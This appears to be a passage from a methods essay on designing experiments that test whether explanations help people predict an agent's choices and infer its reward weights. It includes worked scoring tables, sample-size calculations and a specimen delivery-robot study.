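- A test of the next action rules out explanations that name the next action.
- A test of the goal rules out explanations that name the goal.
- A test of what would have to change for the agent to act differently rules out most counterfactual explanations, because they usually state exactly that.

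One proposal is to ask people about the agent's sub-goals, such as which bridge a soldier in a game is heading for. An explanation can then mention both the next step and the final goal without revealing the answer. But there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the situations by hand.

To check whether the explanations give away the answers, experimenters can give them, along with the questions, to a few people who never see the agent. If these people do as well as the participants, the text contains the answers. The experimenters can also keep the explanation and change the question to ask what the agent will do on a new map, because someone who has read the weights in the explanation can't copy that answer from them.

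The tutorial needs the same check, since it can give answers away too, as it may have done in the strategy game.

### Questions that separate rival values

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so a correct prediction is evidence about a participant's beliefs only if other plausible beliefs would have led to a different prediction. Before choosing the questions, experimenters should list the reward weights a participant might reasonably think the agent has, work out the agent's best action under each, and keep the situations where those actions differ.

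In the two-route example, route B always offers two gold bars. Three maps are enough to tell four candidate weights on time apart:

| Weight on time | A saves 4 minutes | A saves 2 minutes | A saves 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B | B | B |
| 0.4 | A | B | B |
| 0.6 | A | A | B |
| 0.8 | A | A | A |

Fifty questions about the first map would distinguish only the first row from the rest. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) applies this idea to machines by looking for a short set of questions that a robot can answer correctly only if its values match a person's. In one small grid world, the questions include whether the robot would rather reach the end or keep crossing white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to blue ones. A simpler method that picks situations only by how much is at stake produced many redundant questions, and the same problem would arise in a test for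 people.

People can also answer from common sense, or by projecting their own values onto the agent, instead of using the explanation. Common sense may have led people to favour survival in the Ms. Pacman study, and projection could earn a good score in the scout game.

Giving the agent unusual values reduces both problems, but using two agents with opposite values is better. Suppose half the participants, chosen at random, watch an agent that ranks time above gold above safety, and the other half watch one with the reverse ranking. Someone who ignores the agent gives the same answer whichever one she watches. If that answer has a tau of 1 for one agent, it has a tau of −1 for the other, so people who ignore the agent average 0 whatever their own values are. If the two agents also take different routes on every test map, the predictions of people who ignore the agent average 50% accuracy.

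A person can also predict well by expecting the agent to repeat its routine, as with the bottle-opening robot. Experimenters can calculate what this strategy would score and choose questions on which it does no better than guessing. They should also withhold feedback until the test is over, so that people can't learn the routine from it.

### Three ways to score the weights

Once a participant has stated the agent's weights, the experimenters can compare her ranking with the true one, measure how far her numbers are from the true numbers, or work out which choices her weights imply. These scores can disagree completely. Suppose an agent gives 40% to each minute saved, 35% to each gold bar and 25% to each hazard avoided. Three invented participants, Ana, Ben and Cara, estimate its weights:

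| | Time | Gold | Safety | Rank agreement (tau) | Total error in points | Choices implied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 | 35 | 25 | | | |
| Ana | 70 | 20 | 10 | **1.00** | 60 | 2 of 4 |
| Ben | 36 | 38 | 26 | 0.33 | **8** | 3 of 4 |
| Cara | 45 | 25 | 30 | 0.33 | 20 | **4 of 4** |

The last column comes from four choices between routes:

1. Save one minute or collect one gold bar. The agent saves the minute (40 against 35), but Ben's weights imply the gold (38 against 36).
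2. Save one minute, or collect one gold bar and avoid one hazard. The agent takes the gold and avoids the hazard (60 against 40), but Ana's weights imply saving the minute (70 against 30).
3. Save one minute or collect two gold bars. The agent collects the gold (70 against 40), but Ana's weights again imply saving the minute (70 against 40).
4. Save two minutes or collect one gold bar. Everyone's weights imply the agent's choice, which is to save the time.

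Ana ranks the goals in the right order but greatly exaggerates the importance of time. Ben is nearly right about everything but swaps two goals that are almost equally important. The choice questions show which of their errors would matter to someone relying on the agent, but the results depend on which questions are asked. A fifth question that offered one gold bar against one hazard would reveal Cara's mistake, and her score would fall to four out of five, the same as Ben's.

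The experimenters can also measure how much reward a mistaken choice would lose, as Sanneman and Shah proposed for paths that people demonstrate themselves. Ben's one mistake loses 5 points and Ana's two lose 50. This is fairer to Ben than just marking his answer wrong.

Rankings and distances also depend on the units. If the experimenters count time in half-minutes, each unit of time is worth half as much to the agent. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%, they become 25% for time, about 44% for gold and 31% for safety. Time has fallen from first place to last, although the agent's behavior has not changed. Participants therefore need to know what one unit of each goal is before they can rank the goals. The choices implied by their weights do not depend on the units, provided that everyone uses the same ones, so choices are the best main score. The ranking and the distance can be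 reported beside it to show what kind of mistake people made.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the control group gets 60% of its predictions right and the explanation raises this to 70%. The experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (the study's *power*) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. With one question per person, the standard formula for the number in each group is:

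n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.01, or about 356 people per group.

Asking each person ten questions reduces this number, though not to a tenth. Some people are better at the task than others, so one person's answers resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the number of answers has to grow by this factor:

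1 + (questions per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

Each group then needs 356 × 1.9, or about 676 answers, which is 68 people answering ten questions each. With twenty questions each, 52 people would be enough, but each group needs at least 36 people however many questions they answer. If the correlation is 0.3 and each person answers ten questions, each group needs 132 people.

Most of the groups in the table had 30 to 45 people. If each person answers ten questions and the correlation is 0.1, a study with 30 people per group has only a 46% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, and a study with 45 per group has a 63% chance. Groups of 30 could reliably detect a gap of about 15 percentage points, which is roughly what Edmonds and colleagues found between the plan display and no explanation.

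Small studies can also overestimate the gap between groups. With 30 people per group, the observed gap must be at least 10.5 points to be significant, so if the true gap is 10 points, every significant result overstates it.

Lee and colleagues used groups of 68, which happens to match the calculation, and gave each participant 12 test grids, but their main score was lost reward. Towers and colleagues asked only four questions about each explanation. They write that they would now consider showing each person three kinds of explanation and asking ten or twelve questions about each.

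The calculation covers a single comparison. An experiment that compares an explanation with two control groups should use a stricter significance threshold for each comparison, such as 2.5%. That raises the required sample size to about 82 people per group.

### A specimen design

The following experiment would test both value inference and action prediction in the same people. It uses a delivery robot that chooses between two routes, and participants see what each route offers. Half of them watch a hasty robot, which gives 50% to each minute saved, 30% to each gold bar and 20% to each hazard avoided. The others watch a cautious robot, whose weights are 20%, 30% and 50%. The robots disagree on every test map, as in these examples:

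| One route offers | The other offers | Hasty robot takes | Cautious robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute saved | 1 hazard avoided | The minute (50 against 20) | The safer route (50 against 20) |
| 1 minute saved | 1 gold bar | The minute (50 against 30) | The gold (30 against 20) |
| 6 gold bars | 2 minutes saved and 3 hazards avoided | The gold (180 against 160) | The other route (190 against 180) |

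Knowing the order of the robot's priorities is enough for the first two maps. The third also requires a good idea of how large the weights are.

The experimenters recruit 270 people and randomly assign each to one robot and one of three groups. With 90 people per group, they can lose eight from each and still have 82. Before collecting any data, they publish their main comparisons and their rules for excluding people, and the rules use only checks that everyone takes. Each participant then goes through these steps:

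1. She learns the rules and the units, answers questions to show that she has understood them, and states how she would weigh the three goals herself. The tutorial does not mention what the robot wants.
2. She watches eight clips of the robot choosing a route, each for 45 seconds. One group sees only the clips. Another also reads a description, such as "The robot took the left route, turned twice and arrived at the depot." The third reads an explanation of the same length, such as "The robot gave up one gold bar because saving a minute mattered more."
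3. The clips and texts disappear. She predicts the robot's route on ten new maps, rates her confidence in each prediction, and receives no feedback.
4. She sets three sliders to the robot's weights. Half the participants do this before step 3, because stating the weights may change how people predict.
5. She sees the robot's true weights and predicts its route on five more maps.

Before recruiting anyone, the experimenters check that an ideal observer could answer all ten questions in step 3 from the eight clips alone, because otherwise the groups without explanations would face an impossible test. The experimenters also check that no explanation states the full ranking or describes a test map.

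The main score for the slider test is how many of the robot's ten choices a person's slider settings correctly predict. This puts both tests on the same scale, and people who ignore the robot average five out of ten on each. The ten predictions all come from one setting of the sliders, so they count as a single measurement per person. With 82 people per group, the slider test could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation.

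Comparing each person's two scores shows what went wrong. If someone's sliders imply nine correct choices but she predicts only five, she knew the weights but didn't manage to use them, and step 5 shows whether the arithmetic was the difficulty. Someone who predicts nine correctly with sliders that imply five has probably found a pattern in the clips without working out the robot's weights. Both patterns should occur, since knowing the weights and producing the right behaviour were separate factors in Sanneman's factor analysis.

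Participants state their own weights in step 1 so that projection can be checked directly. If a participant's sliders in step 4 are closer to her own weights than to the robot's, she has probably projected her own values onto the robot. The confidence ratings do not count towards success, but they would show whether an explanation gives people strong but wrong beliefs about the agent. Gyevnar and Towers note that such beliefs can leave people worse off than those who had no explanation.

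### Artificial tasks and lay participants

An engineer might object that this experiment has little to do with her work. The robot has three goals, two routes and a reward function that fits in one sentence. The agents she debugs may take thousands of actions, their training reward may describe their behaviour badly, and possibly nobody knows their true weights. The participants are new to the system and study it for half an hour, while she has worked on hers for months. She may already know what a helpful explanation would teach them, and may need one that they would find confusing.

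Much of this is right. Even among the students in the strategy game, explanations seemed to make less difference to those who already knew the genre. Gyevnar and Towers accept simple grids as a necessary first step but want the field to move on to environments closer to real use. They also argue that an explanation that works well for someone debugging an agent may work poorly for an ordinary user, so researchers should not assume that a result from one audience applies to the other.

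But the simplicity makes the answers possible to score. An experimenter who doesn't know the agent's weights cannot tell whether a participant has inferred them, and if the task is so complicated that even an ideal observer couldn't answer, low scores are weak evidence about the explanation. The lay participants are also a reasonable choice when the future users are passengers or people with a robot at home. A failure in the specimen experiment would be a warning for those users, since their robots will have more goals to explain. If the explanation succeeds, a more realistic test would be justified, but its result would still be uncertain.

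That next test can keep most of the same safeguards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* used a real robot arm to compare explanations with watching, and let people get used to guiding the arm before the experiment began. Each of its 12 participants tried every condition and so served as their own control, which suits a small study. Recruiting enough experts for separate groups would be much harder. With 12 engineers per group, 30 questions per engineer and the same correlation of 0.1, the experimenters could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more.
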